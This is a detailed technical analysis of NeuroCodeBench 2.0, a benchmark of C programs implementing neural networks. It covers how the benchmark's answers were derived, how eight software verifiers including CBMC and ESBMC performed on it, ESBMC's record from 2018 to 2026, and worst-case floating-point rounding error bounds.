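Some properties relate a function's outputs at two inputs. For example, a function never decreases if f(x₁) is at most f(x₂) for every x₁ below x₂. There are about 2^63 such pairs of float32 numbers, but it is enough to compare neighbouring numbers, because if f(x₁) is greater than f(x₂), the output must fall at some step between x₁ and x₂. About 4.3 billion comparisons therefore settle the question for all pairs. SoftSign fails the test between 15 + 2^−20 and the next float32 number, where its output drops by 2^−24. The test must treat any NaN output as a failure, because comparisons with NaN are false and a NaN between two outputs could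 hide a drop. It must also check that positive and negative zero give equal outputs, since C treats the two inputs as equal.

One activation function in the benchmark, GLU, takes two inputs:

GLU(x, y) = x · logistic(y)

Testing all 2^64 pairs at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Manino and colleagues list GLU's six properties under exhaustive testing but do not explain how they tested the pairs.

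At least the two monotonicity properties don't require exhaustive testing, if each concerns one input with the other held fixed. For a fixed y, the program multiplies x by a number that is never negative, and a correctly rounded product can't fall as a finite x rises. For a fixed positive x, the product can fall only if the computed logistic function falls, which the neighbour test on that one-input function would detect. Similar arguments may cover the other four properties, so the answers could well be right even if the testing was not exhaustive.

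A more general limitation is that an exhaustive run tests only one maths library. The benchmark's answers assume correct rounding, so some may be wrong for other libraries, as Manino and colleagues acknowledge. One example is the property e^x ≥ x + 1. The true e^x is never below x + 1, and rounding preserves order, so a correctly rounded library always satisfies the property. But close to zero the two sides often round to the same number, so a library that returns the next floating-point number down for e^x violates it. The answer doesn't depend on the library if a property's limit is well away from the values the function can take.

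Exhaustive testing also works for a whole network if it has only one input. Manino and colleagues trained 16 ReLU networks to imitate the polynomial

g(x) = 0.125x⁴ − 0.25x³ − 0.75x² + x + 0.5

from 100 points between −2 and 3. They then evaluated each network on every float32 number in that range, about 2.15 billion of them, to find where it was furthest from g. The precondition is an interval of width 0.1 around that point. On this interval, the harness compares the network with a straight line that approximates g and requires the difference to stay below a limit.

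Each network has six such limits, each twice the previous one. Three are smaller than the largest difference on the interval, which makes the property unsafe, and three are larger, which makes it safe. A change in compiler or in the order of additions won't change the answer unless a limit is almost equal to that largest difference.

### Turning logical formulae into networks

Another way to get a known answer is to start from a problem in logic. A Boolean formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. It is easy to write formulae whose satisfiability is known, and a ReLU network can evaluate them. Consider this formula with two clauses, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

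(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets one neuron, which returns 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

c₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

c₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

In general, a variable has weight −1 if it appears plainly in the clause and +1 if it appears negated, and the bias is 1 minus the number of negated variables. The network's first output subtracts the clause neurons from 1:

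y₁ = 1 − c₁ − c₂

| x₁ | x₂ | c₁ | c₂ | y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

So y₁ is 1 exactly when the formula is true. But the network also accepts fractions between 0 and 1, so it needs a second output to detect them. Each input contributes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

to y₂. This equals x when x is at most ½, and 1 − x when x is larger, so it is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The sum y₂ is therefore zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The harness reports an error if y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which makes the program unsafe if the formula is satisfiable and safe if it isn't. In the example, the input (0, 1) is a counterexample.

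To make an unsatisfiable formula, Manino and colleagues start with the contradiction x₁ ∧ ¬x₁. They then repeatedly replace a clause with two copies of itself, adding a new variable to one copy and its negation to the other. Doing this to both original clauses gives

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

No true-or-false assignment satisfies this formula, but if both inputs are ½, all four clause neurons return 0 and y₁ is 1. Only the second output, which is also 1 for these inputs, prevents a false counterexample.

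An earlier version of this construction, from a proof by Katz and colleagues that neural network verification is NP-complete, used a different test for fractions:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small positive number. Manino and colleagues point out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. At x = ½, for example, the left side is zero. A benchmark built with this test would have labelled some unsafe programs safe.

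To make a satisfiable formula, the researchers choose an assignment first and then add random clauses that it satisfies. The formulae have between 5 and 144 variables and one to six times as many clauses. The repository also contains the formulae in DIMACS, the standard format for SAT solvers (emanino, *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*), so anyone can use one to recheck the answers.

The construction is exact over the reals, and a short analysis suggests that its answers also hold in float32. A satisfying assignment consists of zeros and ones, so every intermediate result is a small whole number that the program computes exactly.

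The safe programs need more care because the test for fractions is not exact in float32. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2^−30, their sum rounds to 1 and y₂ is 0, although x₂ is neither 0 nor 1. But the rounding errors in y₂ add up to less than 0.003 even with 144 inputs, so any input that passes the test is very close to a true-or-false assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, that assignment makes some clause false. That clause's neuron then returns nearly 1 and keeps y₁ close to 0, far below the 1 needed for a violation.

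The largest of these networks has 144 inputs and 1,152 hidden neurons, giving it about 170,000 parameters, the most in the benchmark. It is simple for its size, because a quarter of its hidden neurons have only one non-zero weight each, and every non-zero weight is −1, 1 or 2.

VNN-COMP now uses the same idea to test real-valued verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues included a set of SAT networks in the 2025 competition as a "Verifier Test", and Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition used 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulae.

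### Networks that can't change too fast

For another category, Manino and colleagues trained 18 networks built from layers designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a network's outputs for two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between those inputs. The networks have k inputs, where k is 2, 3 or 4, and each input varies between −1.6 and −1.4. No point in this region is more than 0.1√k from the centre, so the output can't exceed its value at the centre by more than 0.1√k. Each network has three safe properties, which limit this increase to one, two and four times 0.1√k.

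The Lipschitz bound is a theorem about real arithmetic, and the program rounds. The slack is probably ample even for the tightest limit. The networks learned to imitate the product, over all inputs, of

0.75 cos(0.75x) − 0.5 sin(x)

With two inputs, this function rises by about 0.074 from the centre to the highest corner, while the limit is 0.141. A network that approximates it reasonably well therefore leaves a margin of around 0.07. Rounding errors in networks this small should be thousands of times smaller than that margin.

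Some of the unsafe answers have weaker support. The researchers tried 10 million random inputs per network and recorded the highest output, ŷ. They then limited the rise above the centre to the whole, half or a quarter of the rise they had observed. The input that produced ŷ is a counterexample to the half and quarter limits, but it satisfies the full limit, f(x) ≤ ŷ, with equality. As described, 18 of the 54 unsafe answers are therefore correct only if some untested input gives an output above ŷ. This is very likely, because random samples rarely hit the exact maximum, but the sampling doesn't prove it. Testing the corners of the region might supply the missing counterexamples.

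### Hopfield networks and limits without slack

A Hopfield network can correct wrong signs in a list. In the benchmark, the correct list is all ones. Of the d input entries, d/2 − 1 can take any value between −1 and 1, and the rest are 1. The first pass applies an activation function, SoftSign or tanh, to each entry. Each later pass replaces every entry with the activation of the sum of all entries. Manino and colleagues built 40 of these networks, with 4 to 64 entries and one to four passes, and wrote two properties for each.

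With four entries and SoftSign, only one entry is free. If it starts at −1, the first pass gives (−½, ½, ½, ½), which sum to 1. The next three passes set every entry to 1/2, then 2/3, then 8/11, or about 0.727. If it starts at 1, the fourth pass gives 32/43, or about 0.744. Over the reals, raising an input never lowers an output, so every other starting value gives a result between these two. Manino and colleagues therefore ran each network on only the two extreme inputs and used the outputs as limits.

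This argument relies on the activation function never decreasing, which is false for SoftSign in float32. The following calculation, for 32 entries and two passes, gives an output above the supposed maximum:

1. If every entry is 1, the first pass turns each into ½. The total is 16, and the second pass gives 16/17, which float32 stores as about 0.94117647.
2. Now lower one free entry to 1 − 12 × 2^−20, about 0.9999886. The first pass turns it into ½ − 3 × 2^−20, and the total becomes 16 − 3 × 2^−20.
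3. SoftSign adds 1 to the total. The exact sum, 17 − 3 × 2^−20, is halfway between two float32 numbers, and the program rounds it down to 17 − 4 × 2^−20.
4. The smaller denominator makes the quotient come out as about 0.94117653, one ulp above the result for the larger input.

If a harness used the output from the first step as its upper limit, this input would violate a property that the benchmark labels safe. This is an analysis of the published method, not a reported error in a benchmark file. Loosening the limit by a millionth would prevent the violation, but Manino and colleagues describe limits equal to the extreme outputs. The SoftSign files that have an upper limit would be worth checking.

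The argument does work for tanh if the library rounds correctly, since a correctly rounded tanh never decreases. But a limit without slack caused an error in the benchmark's first version. One file, for a tanh network with eight entries and four passes, had the expected answer "safe", although the outputs approach 1 without always reaching it. After four passes, they are close to tanh(8), or about 0.99999977, which float32 can distinguish from 1. With 16 entries, they would be close to tanh(16), which rounds to exactly 1. Chalupa submitted the correction to SV-COMP's benchmark collection in *Fix the verdict* (2023).

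### Single layers

The 86 properties of single layers also follow from known mathematics. They cover seven types of layer with 2 to 10 inputs. For example, an affine layer whose matrix is the identity should return its input unchanged, and the outputs of softmax should add up to 1.

Some of these facts hold exactly in float32. Max pooling, for instance, only selects the largest of several inputs, so it does no rounding. Others need a tolerance for rounding error. In real arithmetic, an average never exceeds its largest input, but in float32 it can. If a program adds three copies of 1.5 + 2^−22 and divides by 3, the sum rounds up and the result is 1.5 + 3 × 2^−23, one ulp larger than each input.

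Manino and colleagues list the types of property for each layer but do not explain each answer. Whether rounding could overturn a safe answer therefore depends on the limits in the files. An input that violates the property can confirm an unsafe answer directly.

### Problems taken from VNN-COMP

The last two categories use six networks that researchers had trained for practical tasks. Three estimate probability densities for an F-16's ground collision avoidance system, a ground robot and an oscillator. The other three control a pole-balancing cart, an aircraft joining a formation and a docking spacecraft. VNN-COMP 2022 had 333 properties for these networks.

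The C code reproduced a violation for 206 of the 208 properties that verifiers had declared unsafe. Manino and colleagues dropped the other two. Relabelling them as safe would have been a mistake, because other inputs might still violate them.

The 125 safe answers in these categories, 28% of the benchmark's safe answers, have no comparable support. Manino and colleagues concede that the translation to C loses any guarantee for these answers and that they have to trust the real-valued verifiers. An answer may be wrong because the verifier was wrong about f, or because rounding makes the C program violate the property even though f satisfies it.

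The second problem may be most likely in the probability density networks, because both dropped properties came from them. Those two were among the 15 properties of these networks originally labelled unsafe, while none of the 193 unsafe properties of the control networks failed the test. Some of the probability density properties may therefore hold or fail by margins as small as the rounding error, so their 22 safe answers deserve more suspicion than the other 103. The evidence is thin, though, because a verifier can also return a point at the boundary of a much larger violation.

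A wrong "safe" label can be corrected if a verifier finds a counterexample and running the C program on it reproduces the violation. Anyone scoring tools on these two categories should therefore run such counterexamples before counting them as errors. If the verifier also answers "safe", it gets credit for a wrong verdict, and the mistake doesn't show in the scores.

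## What eight software verifiers got right and wrong

Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on the 912 programs of NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Because the correct verdicts were known in advance, they could count the verifiers' mistakes. The verifiers returned a verdict in only 14% of the runs, and 22% of those verdicts were wrong.

### The set-up

The researchers ran the SV-COMP 2024 version of each tool, with the settings its developers had chosen for that competition. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores per program. Processor time adds up across cores, so a tool that kept all four busy had less than four minutes of elapsed time. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the same limits for the 2026 competition.

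Manino and colleagues used the tools as an expert user who can install and run them but doesn't modify them or search for better options. Some tools probably lost a few verdicts as a result. CPAchecker, for example, stopped with an error on programs that call `memset`, a standard C function for filling memory. The researchers left off the option that would have enabled such calls, even though it appeared in the error message.

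All five researchers who ran the study help develop ESBMC, one of the eight tools. They state that they treated it as an external tool and did not change it for the study. But some of them had also written the first version of the benchmark, which gave them a subtler advantage because they knew its programs before their competitors did. The programs and results are public, so other teams can check the scores.

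### The verdicts

The last column of this table is not from the study. It applies SV-COMP's scoring rules, explained below, to the study's counts.

| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict | SV-COMP points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 | −1,499 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 | 238 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 | −1,153 |
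| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 | −247 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 | 55 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 | −147 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 | 26 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 | 15 |

On average, a tool was right on 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%. The study's text reports 440 inconclusive results for CBMC, but the entries in its table add up to 420, the number needed for CBMC's results to total 912.

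At least 43% of the inconclusive runs ended because the tool ran out of time, and 17% because it ran out of memory. In most of the others the tool gave up, often within seconds, because the program contained something it did not support. 2LS gave up on 894 programs, but only 180 programs call the forbidden maths functions described earlier, so those functions can't fully explain this.

Violations were easier to find than proofs. Across all eight tools, 15% of runs on unsafe programs ended in a correct verdict, compared with 7% of runs on safe ones. CBMC accounts for most of that difference.

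### Why the number of correct verdicts means little

A verifier that always returned "unsafe" would be right on 462 of the 912 programs, 91 more than CBMC, the tool with the most correct verdicts. The number of correct verdicts is therefore useful only alongside the number of wrong ones.

SV-COMP combines the two into a score. Under the rules Beyer and Strejček set out, a tool gains 2 points for correctly reporting that a program is safe and 1 for correctly reporting a violation. It loses 16 points for a false alarm (an "unsafe" verdict on a safe program) and 32 for a false assurance (a "safe" verdict on an unsafe one). The program that always answers "unsafe" would score −6,738. A tool that never gave a verdict would score zero and beat four of the eight tools in the study.

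These scores are approximate because SV-COMP also requires a separate program to confirm the evidence for a reported violation, and Manino and colleagues skipped this step.

The penalties are a convention, and an engineer may prefer to know how far to trust each verdict. All 66 of CBMC's "safe" verdicts and all 44 of Pinaka's were correct, but only 72% of CBMC's "unsafe" verdicts and 46% of Pinaka's were. PeSCo had the opposite pattern, with all 25 of its "unsafe" verdicts correct but 10 of its 34 "safe" verdicts wrong.

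Such percentages also depend on the mix of programs. About half of the benchmark's properties are false, but an engineer checking a nearly finished product would expect most properties to hold. CBMC reported a violation for 66% of the unsafe programs and 27% of the safe ones. At these rates, on a product where 95 of 100 properties hold, CBMC would report about 3 real violations and 26 false ones.

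ESBMC made no errors, but this is only limited evidence that it is reliable. If its 76 "safe" verdicts were a random sample from a larger set of programs, they would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 4% (at the 95% confidence level). They are not a random sample, so that figure is only a rough guide. A later version of ESBMC did make errors on the same benchmark.

### False alarms

CBMC, Pinaka and Ultimate Automizer produced all 215 false alarms. Most of CBMC's arose because it assumed too little about what maths library functions return. The counterexamples often had zeros or NaNs as inputs.

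The other 24 or so must have a different cause, because they involve the ReLU networks built from logical formulae, which call none of these functions. When Manino and colleagues ran the programs on CBMC's counterexamples, the outputs did not violate the property. CBMC's model of these programs must therefore differ from what the compiled code does, but the researchers did not investigate why.

Some of CBMC's correct "unsafe" verdicts may also be right for the wrong reason. If a verifier lets `tanhf` return almost any number, it may find a spurious counterexample both for a safe program that uses `tanhf` and for an unsafe one. The benchmark counts the first verdict as wrong and the second as correct, although both rest on spurious counterexamples. Running the program on each reported counterexample would show which are real. In this study only CBMC and ESBMC supplied complete counterexamples,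 so the researchers could not check Pinaka's false alarms this way.

Using Pinaka to check CBMC's verdicts would add little, because the two tools share a framework. On the 58 programs that test maths functions, each gave 22 correct verdicts and 33 wrong ones.

### PeSCo's false assurances

PeSCo's ten wrong "safe" verdicts are more serious than any of these false alarms, because a "safe" verdict comes with no counterexample to check. All ten concern networks built from logical formulae, a category in which PeSCo gave no correct verdicts. The researchers can easily refute them because they know a violating input for each unsafe network in the benchmark, but an engineer with a trained network has no such input.

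PeSCo runs CPAchecker's analyses in its own order. CPAchecker itself gave no verdict on any of these networks. PeSCo may have selected an analysis that CPAchecker's strategy avoids or never reaches, but the study doesn't identify the cause of the fault.

Almost all wrong verdicts, whether "safe" or "unsafe", came within the first few seconds, while correct ones were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds. So more computing time would probably not have prevented the errors. An engineer can be suspicious of a very quick verdict on a complicated program, but shouldn't discard it, because some correct verdicts were also quick.

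### How success falls with size

The next table gives the average share of programs that the eight tools solved in each category, followed by the correct and wrong verdicts of the three tools that solved the most.

| Category | Programs | Average solved | CBMC | ESBMC | Pinaka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 69 / 7 | 72 / 0 | 59 / 13 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 23 / 33 | 27 / 0 | 19 / 36 |
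| Maths functions | 58 | 16% | 22 / 33 | 25 / 0 | 22 / 33 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 55 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 14 / 0 |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 41 / 24 | 16 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 45 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 36 / 24 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 80 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

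The order of the first three rows matches how many of the programs call the maths library. All of the maths programs call it, as do 77% of the activation programs and 44% of the layer programs. Size does not explain the order, because the tools did better on layers than on single calls to `expf`, even though a layer is a larger piece of code.

The averages also understate the performance of the best tools, because 2LS and DIVINE gave almost no verdicts. ESBMC solved 84% of the single layers and made no errors. An engineer could use it today to check a layer with up to ten inputs, the largest size in that category.

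Whole networks are much harder to verify. The last two categories contain the networks from VNN-COMP 2022, which have between 64 and 512 neurons. Only CBMC solved any of them, and no tool solved any of the probability density programs. In the 2022 competition, real-valued verifiers together decided all of these properties. The comparison gives an idea of the gap between the two kinds of tool, although the real-valued verifiers had the easier task of reasoning about f.

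CBMC did well on whole networks, giving 180 correct verdicts and no wrong ones on the Lipschitz, polynomial and reinforcement learning programs. Since it correctly declared only 66 programs safe in the entire benchmark, at least 114 of the 180 must be violations it found. These categories also contain 205 safe programs, and CBMC raised no false alarm on any of them, so it can't have been labeling programs unsafe indiscriminately. It was the most productive tool in the study for finding bugs in ReLU networks, provided engineers rerun its counterexamples.

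### Where ESBMC stops

Manino and colleagues chose ESBMC to examine the limits more closely because it had solved the most programs among the tools that made no errors. They looked at three categories of networks that gradually increase in size.

In the Lipschitz category, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 programs. Ten of the 16 use the smallest networks, whose layers are four neurons wide. On wider networks, it solved only unsafe programs, which require just one counterexample. By the researchers' formula, a network of width four has 69 to 77 parameters, depending on its number of inputs, so ESBMC proved no property in this category for a network with more than 77 parameters. An ACAS Xu network, which is small by the standards of real-valued verifiers, has about 13,000.

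ESBMC solved 16 of the 96 networks built from logical formulae, namely all 12 with five variables and four of those with eight. The largest eight-variable network in the benchmark has about 700 parameters. The safe programs took considerably longer than the unsafe ones and were the first to time out as the networks grew.

ESBMC's memory use rose with network size at first, then fell to almost nothing for networks with more than about 6,000 parameters. Solving the formula usually takes far more memory than building it, and Manino and colleagues believe the change reflects the stage at which time ran out. If so, ESBMC spent all its time on the larger networks building the formula, and a faster solver alone would not have helped.

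In the polynomial category, ESBMC solved only the six simplest of 96 programs, although exhaustive testing can solve all of them. A program's input interval contains about 840,000 float32 numbers if it lies between 1 and 2, and a test program can try them all within a minute. But exhaustive testing quickly becomes impossible with more inputs. The region for a Lipschitz network with four inputs contains about 8 × 10^24 points.

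A property that holds by a wide margin is usually easier for a real-valued verifier to prove, because even loose bounds are enough. The Lipschitz results fit this pattern, since ESBMC solved only one program that used either of the two limits closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe. In the polynomial category, the programs near the boundary were no harder than the others, and the unsafe ones were easier throughout. But only six programs were solved, so that result is weak evidence.

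### Earlier comparisons

Two earlier projects met the same limits while pursuing other goals. One of them, CEG4N, uses counterexamples to guide how it converts a network to shorter number formats. Its team included two of the researchers behind NeuroCodeBench. When the team compared software verifiers with neural network verifiers, the software verifiers timed out more often. According to Manino and colleagues, such limits push people towards infinite-precision models, which are not sound for the running program.

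C2TACO translates C code for tensor calculations into the language of a specialised compiler, and it needs to check that the translation computes the same thing. The C2TACO paper reports that software verifiers could not prove two matrix multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10, so C2TACO uses testing instead. A tensor of that size has a thousand entries, fewer than many layers in ordinary networks.

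Researchers at CERN compared several verification methods on a small neural network meant to control a cooling tower of the Large Hadron Collider (Lopez-Miguel, 2023, *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code*). The network runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that factories use to operate machinery. It was not the final production version, and the verification was meant to help the engineers find a suitable network.

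*Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023) is a set of files from researchers who checked the same network both as a function and as a program. It contains C code for CBMC, queries for the real-valued verifier nnenum and for the solver Z3, and a script that tests every combination of the inputs. CERN's slides *BE ICS activities* divide such work into three levels: the network's design, the PLC source code and the executable.

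The exhaustive test is the most useful part of this design because its answer doesn't depend on any verifier's model of arithmetic, much like exhaustive testing in NeuroCodeBench. It is possible only because the controller has few enough input combinations to enumerate. An engineer with such a controller could rely on the test as the main evidence and use CBMC and nnenum to cover finer input steps.

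### The first benchmark and the repairs that followed

In 2023, Manino and colleagues carried out the first systematic evaluation of software verifiers on neural network code. They ran six leading tools from that year's SV-COMP on the 607 properties of NeuroCodeBench 1.0. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time, two cores and 6 GB of memory. All six gave many wrong verdicts relative to the number of correct ones. Four of them, including CBMC and ESBMC, printed many warnings about maths functions, even when their verdict was correct. About half of the "unknown" results were timeouts on the larger networks.

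SV-COMP then added the programs to its floating-point category for the 2024 edition. In the competition's training phase, the organisers run every tool on the tasks and show the results to all participants, who can then repair their tools and submit new versions. Most tools gave far fewer wrong verdicts on NeuroCodeBench 1.0 in the official results than in the 2023 evaluation. Several developers told the researchers informally that they had fixed errors in response to the benchmark.

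Several things changed between the two sets of results. The researchers ran the 2023 tests themselves, with less memory and fewer cores than the competition allows, and participants corrected faulty benchmark files before the competition. Neither difference is likely to explain most of the improvement. Only ten files were faulty, and extra memory and cores would hardly have prevented wrong verdicts if these came as quickly in 2023 as they did later.

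More seriously, developers may have fixed only the programs they could see and not the underlying fault. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 allows a partial test, because 305 of its 912 programs are new and the SV-COMP 2024 versions of the verifiers predate its release. ESBMC made no errors on the new programs, which suggests that its repairs were general. PeSCo's ten false assurances were all in a new category.

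CBMC, however, still failed on old programs. At least 61 of its 121 false alarms were on programs already in the first version of the benchmark, including all 24 on Hopfield networks.

### ESBMC from 2018 to 2026

SV-COMP archives the tools that take part, so Manino and colleagues could also run nine yearly versions of ESBMC on NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The points in the last column again come from applying the competition's scoring rules to their counts.

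| Version | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict | SV-COMP points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 83 | 27 | 10 | 73 | 719 | −1,295 |
| 2019 | 113 | 57 | 34 | 89 | 619 | −2,229 |
| 2020 | 114 | 52 | 34 | 89 | 623 | −2,232 |
| 2021 | 119 | 92 | 34 | 81 | 586 | −2,054 |
| 2022 | 350 | 71 | 234 | 81 | 176 | −8,013 |
| 2023 | 345 | 91 | 210 | 85 | 181 | −7,299 |
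| 2024 | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 | 238 |
| 2025 | 134 | 97 | 10 | 0 | 671 | 45 |
| 2026 | 59 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 798 | 173 |

The 2022 and 2023 versions gave by far the most correct verdicts and also by far the most wrong ones. A faulty implementation of k-induction, the method described earlier for proving properties of loops, caused both. The 2022 version declared 78% of the safe programs safe, but also 51% of the unsafe ones. If the correct answers had not been known, this would have looked like a breakthrough, because the tool suddenly decided about 80% of the benchmark.

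The discovery of this fault and the improvements that followed are the strongest evidence that the benchmark was useful. The fault went unnoticed through two rounds of SV-COMP, in which ESBMC ran on thousands of other programs, and the developers found it only after the release of NeuroCodeBench 1.0. They then made correctness on floating-point programs a priority, and ESBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 295 in the 2023 version to none in the 2024 version.

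The tool had problems besides the k-induction fault. The versions from 2019 to 2021 each gave 34 false assurances, and every version before 2024 gave at least 73 false alarms. The 2024 version gave none of these wrong answers, so the developers must have repaired more than one fault or made the tool give up more often. SV-COMP's penalties favour giving up, since one false assurance cancels 16 correct proofs.

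Manino and colleagues describe ESBMC's history in their abstract as "non-monotonic but constant improvements". This is broadly fair for accuracy, because the last three versions gave 0, 10 and 0 wrong verdicts, while every earlier version gave at least 83. The number of correct verdicts does not support the description, since ESBMC solved 110 programs in 2018 and 114 in 2026. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten false assurances, which made it the worst of the three most recent versions under SV-COMP's rules. The 2026 version proved fewer programs safe than the 2018 version (59 against 83), though it found twice as many violations.

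Some of the older version's 83 proofs may have been lucky, since it also declared ten unsafe programs safe. But the fall from 231 correct verdicts to 114 within a year is too large to fit the gradual improvement that the researchers see when they exclude the 2022 and 2023 versions. They report the drop but don't explain it. All 798 inconclusive runs of the 2026 version were timeouts, whereas 212 runs of the 2025 version ran out of memory, so a change in the tool's strategy or settings may have contributed.

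This is also the history of a single tool, written by the people who wrote the benchmark. CBMC's or CPAchecker's could look quite different.

### The official results for 2026

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 was added to the competition's programs for the 2026 edition. Manino and colleagues report that some verifiers improved on it afterwards, but that the effect was smaller than in 2024.

SV-COMP (2026) published scores for its floating-point category, which contains 1,400 programs and has a maximum of 2,371 points. ESBMC had the highest score of any tool. The eight tools from the study scored as follows:

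| Verifier | Points in 2026 | Active team |
|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 1,009 | yes |
| CPAchecker | 824 | yes |
| Ultimate Automizer | 757 | yes |
| 2LS | 637 | no |
| PeSCo | 547 | no |
| DIVINE | 280 | no |
| Pinaka | −351 | no |
| CBMC | −785 | no |

These scores are for a category that combines the neural network programs with several other collections of floating-point code, according to the SV-COMP list of tasks. The category can't include all of NeuroCodeBench 2.0, because it has only 429 unsafe programs and the benchmark has 462. The totals are therefore a poor measure of performance on networks. For example, 2LS earned 637 points in 2026, but the version in the study gave a verdict on only 14 of the 912 NeuroCodeBench programs. In the researchers' own run, the 2026 version of ESBMC gave 114 correct verdicts, which would be worth 173 points, so most of its 1,009 points in SV-COMP probably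 came from other programs. For results on individual networks, emanino advises readers to filter the official table for this category.

CBMC still made many errors on floating-point programs in 2026. Its score of −785 means it gave at least 25 wrong verdicts, or at least 50 if all of them were false alarms. We can't tell from the score how many of those programs were networks.

Five of the eight tools were inactive entries, meaning the organisers ran them although no team had registered them that year. These tools couldn't improve during the training phase because nobody was there to submit repaired versions. They may still be in development, so an engineer should check whether the version in use is the one that competed.

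According to Beyer and Strejček, a tool that reports a violation in this category must supply evidence that another program can confirm, but a "safe" verdict needs no evidence, because the formats and checking programs for proofs of safety are not yet good enough for floating-point code. A correct "safe" verdict therefore earns its two points even if the tool reached it by faulty reasoning. The missing evidence matters more to ordinary users, who don't know the right answer and have no independent way to check the verdict.

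The selection of eight tools also seems to have left out some strong ones. VeriAbsL scored 876 points and BRICK 828, more than any of the eight except ESBMC. Manino and colleagues had excluded VeriAbsL from the 2023 evaluation because of its licence, and BRICK because of technical problems. Neither was in the later study, so their accuracy on neural network code remains to be measured.

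## Bounding the rounding error instead of modelling every bit

Software verifiers scale poorly to whole networks partly because they model every rounding exactly. A method that takes less computation is to keep a proof about the real-valued function f and add a proven bound on how far the program's output can be from f. The bound is usually much larger than the actual error, so the verifier rejects some safe inputs, but it can handle much larger networks.

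### The standard error model

If an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division doesn't overflow, its computed result satisfies

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u and |η| ≤ a

Here ∘ is the operation and fl marks the floating-point result. In float32 with the default rounding, u is 2^−24 and a is 2^−150, half the smallest subnormal number. The η term matters only when a multiplication or division gives a subnormal result, because a subnormal sum is always exact. The verifier has only the limits on δ and η, not their values for a particular operation. The rounding that caused SoftSign's fault raised a number just above 16 by 2^−20, a relative error just under the δ limit of 2^−24.

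Each output of an affine layer is a bias plus a dot product, w₁z₁ + … + w_nz_n. The program rounds each product once, and the product then takes part in at most n − 1 additions, which also round. Ignoring the tiny η terms, the program therefore multiplies each product by at most n factors of the form 1 + δ, so the total relative change to a product is at most (1 + u)^n − 1. If nu is less than 1, this is no more than

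γ_n = nu / (1 − nu)

Adding up the changes to all the products gives

|computed − exact| ≤ γ_n (|w₁z₁| + … + |w_nz_n|)

For n = 1,000 in float32, nu is about 0.0000596046 and γ_n is about 0.0000596082. If the absolute values of the products add up to 50, the error is at most 0.003. That is harmless if the exact sum is 40, but it is 30% of the exact sum if positive and negative products cancel to leave 0.01. In float16, u is 2^−11 and γ_n for the same number of products is 0.95, so the bound is almost useless.

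The bound holds for any order of additions, because each product takes part in at most n − 1 of them however the program groups the terms. It therefore covers a processor that keeps eight running totals as well as one that adds from left to right, and also fused multiply-add, which rounds less often. It doesn't cover Winograd convolution, which rounds different intermediate numbers, or tensor cores that shorten their inputs to TF32.

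Some programs also replace subnormal results with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and offers no supported way to turn it off. The absolute term in the error bound must then rise from 2^−150 to 2^−126, which is still only about 10^−38 per operation, and it must apply to additions too.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and that none of them cancel. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic on Modern Computing Units* (2024) warns that such bounds greatly overestimate the error, especially for low precision and many operations. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) compared the bounds with measurements on four types of GPU and found that, in transformers, the errors of individual operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst case.

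They aimed to detect remote providers that don't run the agreed model. Thresholds based on the measurements stopped every attack they tried, while the worst-case bounds let up to 2.4% of attacks through on one language model. Measured thresholds suit that purpose, but they can't support a proof, because the rounding error on an untested input might exceed them.

### From one layer to the whole network

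Errors from one layer pass into the next, so the verifier needs a bound that follows them through the network. For a ReLU network, let D_k be a limit on the distance between the program's activations after layer k and those of f, for every input in the region. The input itself is exact, so D_0 is zero, and

D_k = α_k D_{k−1} + β_k
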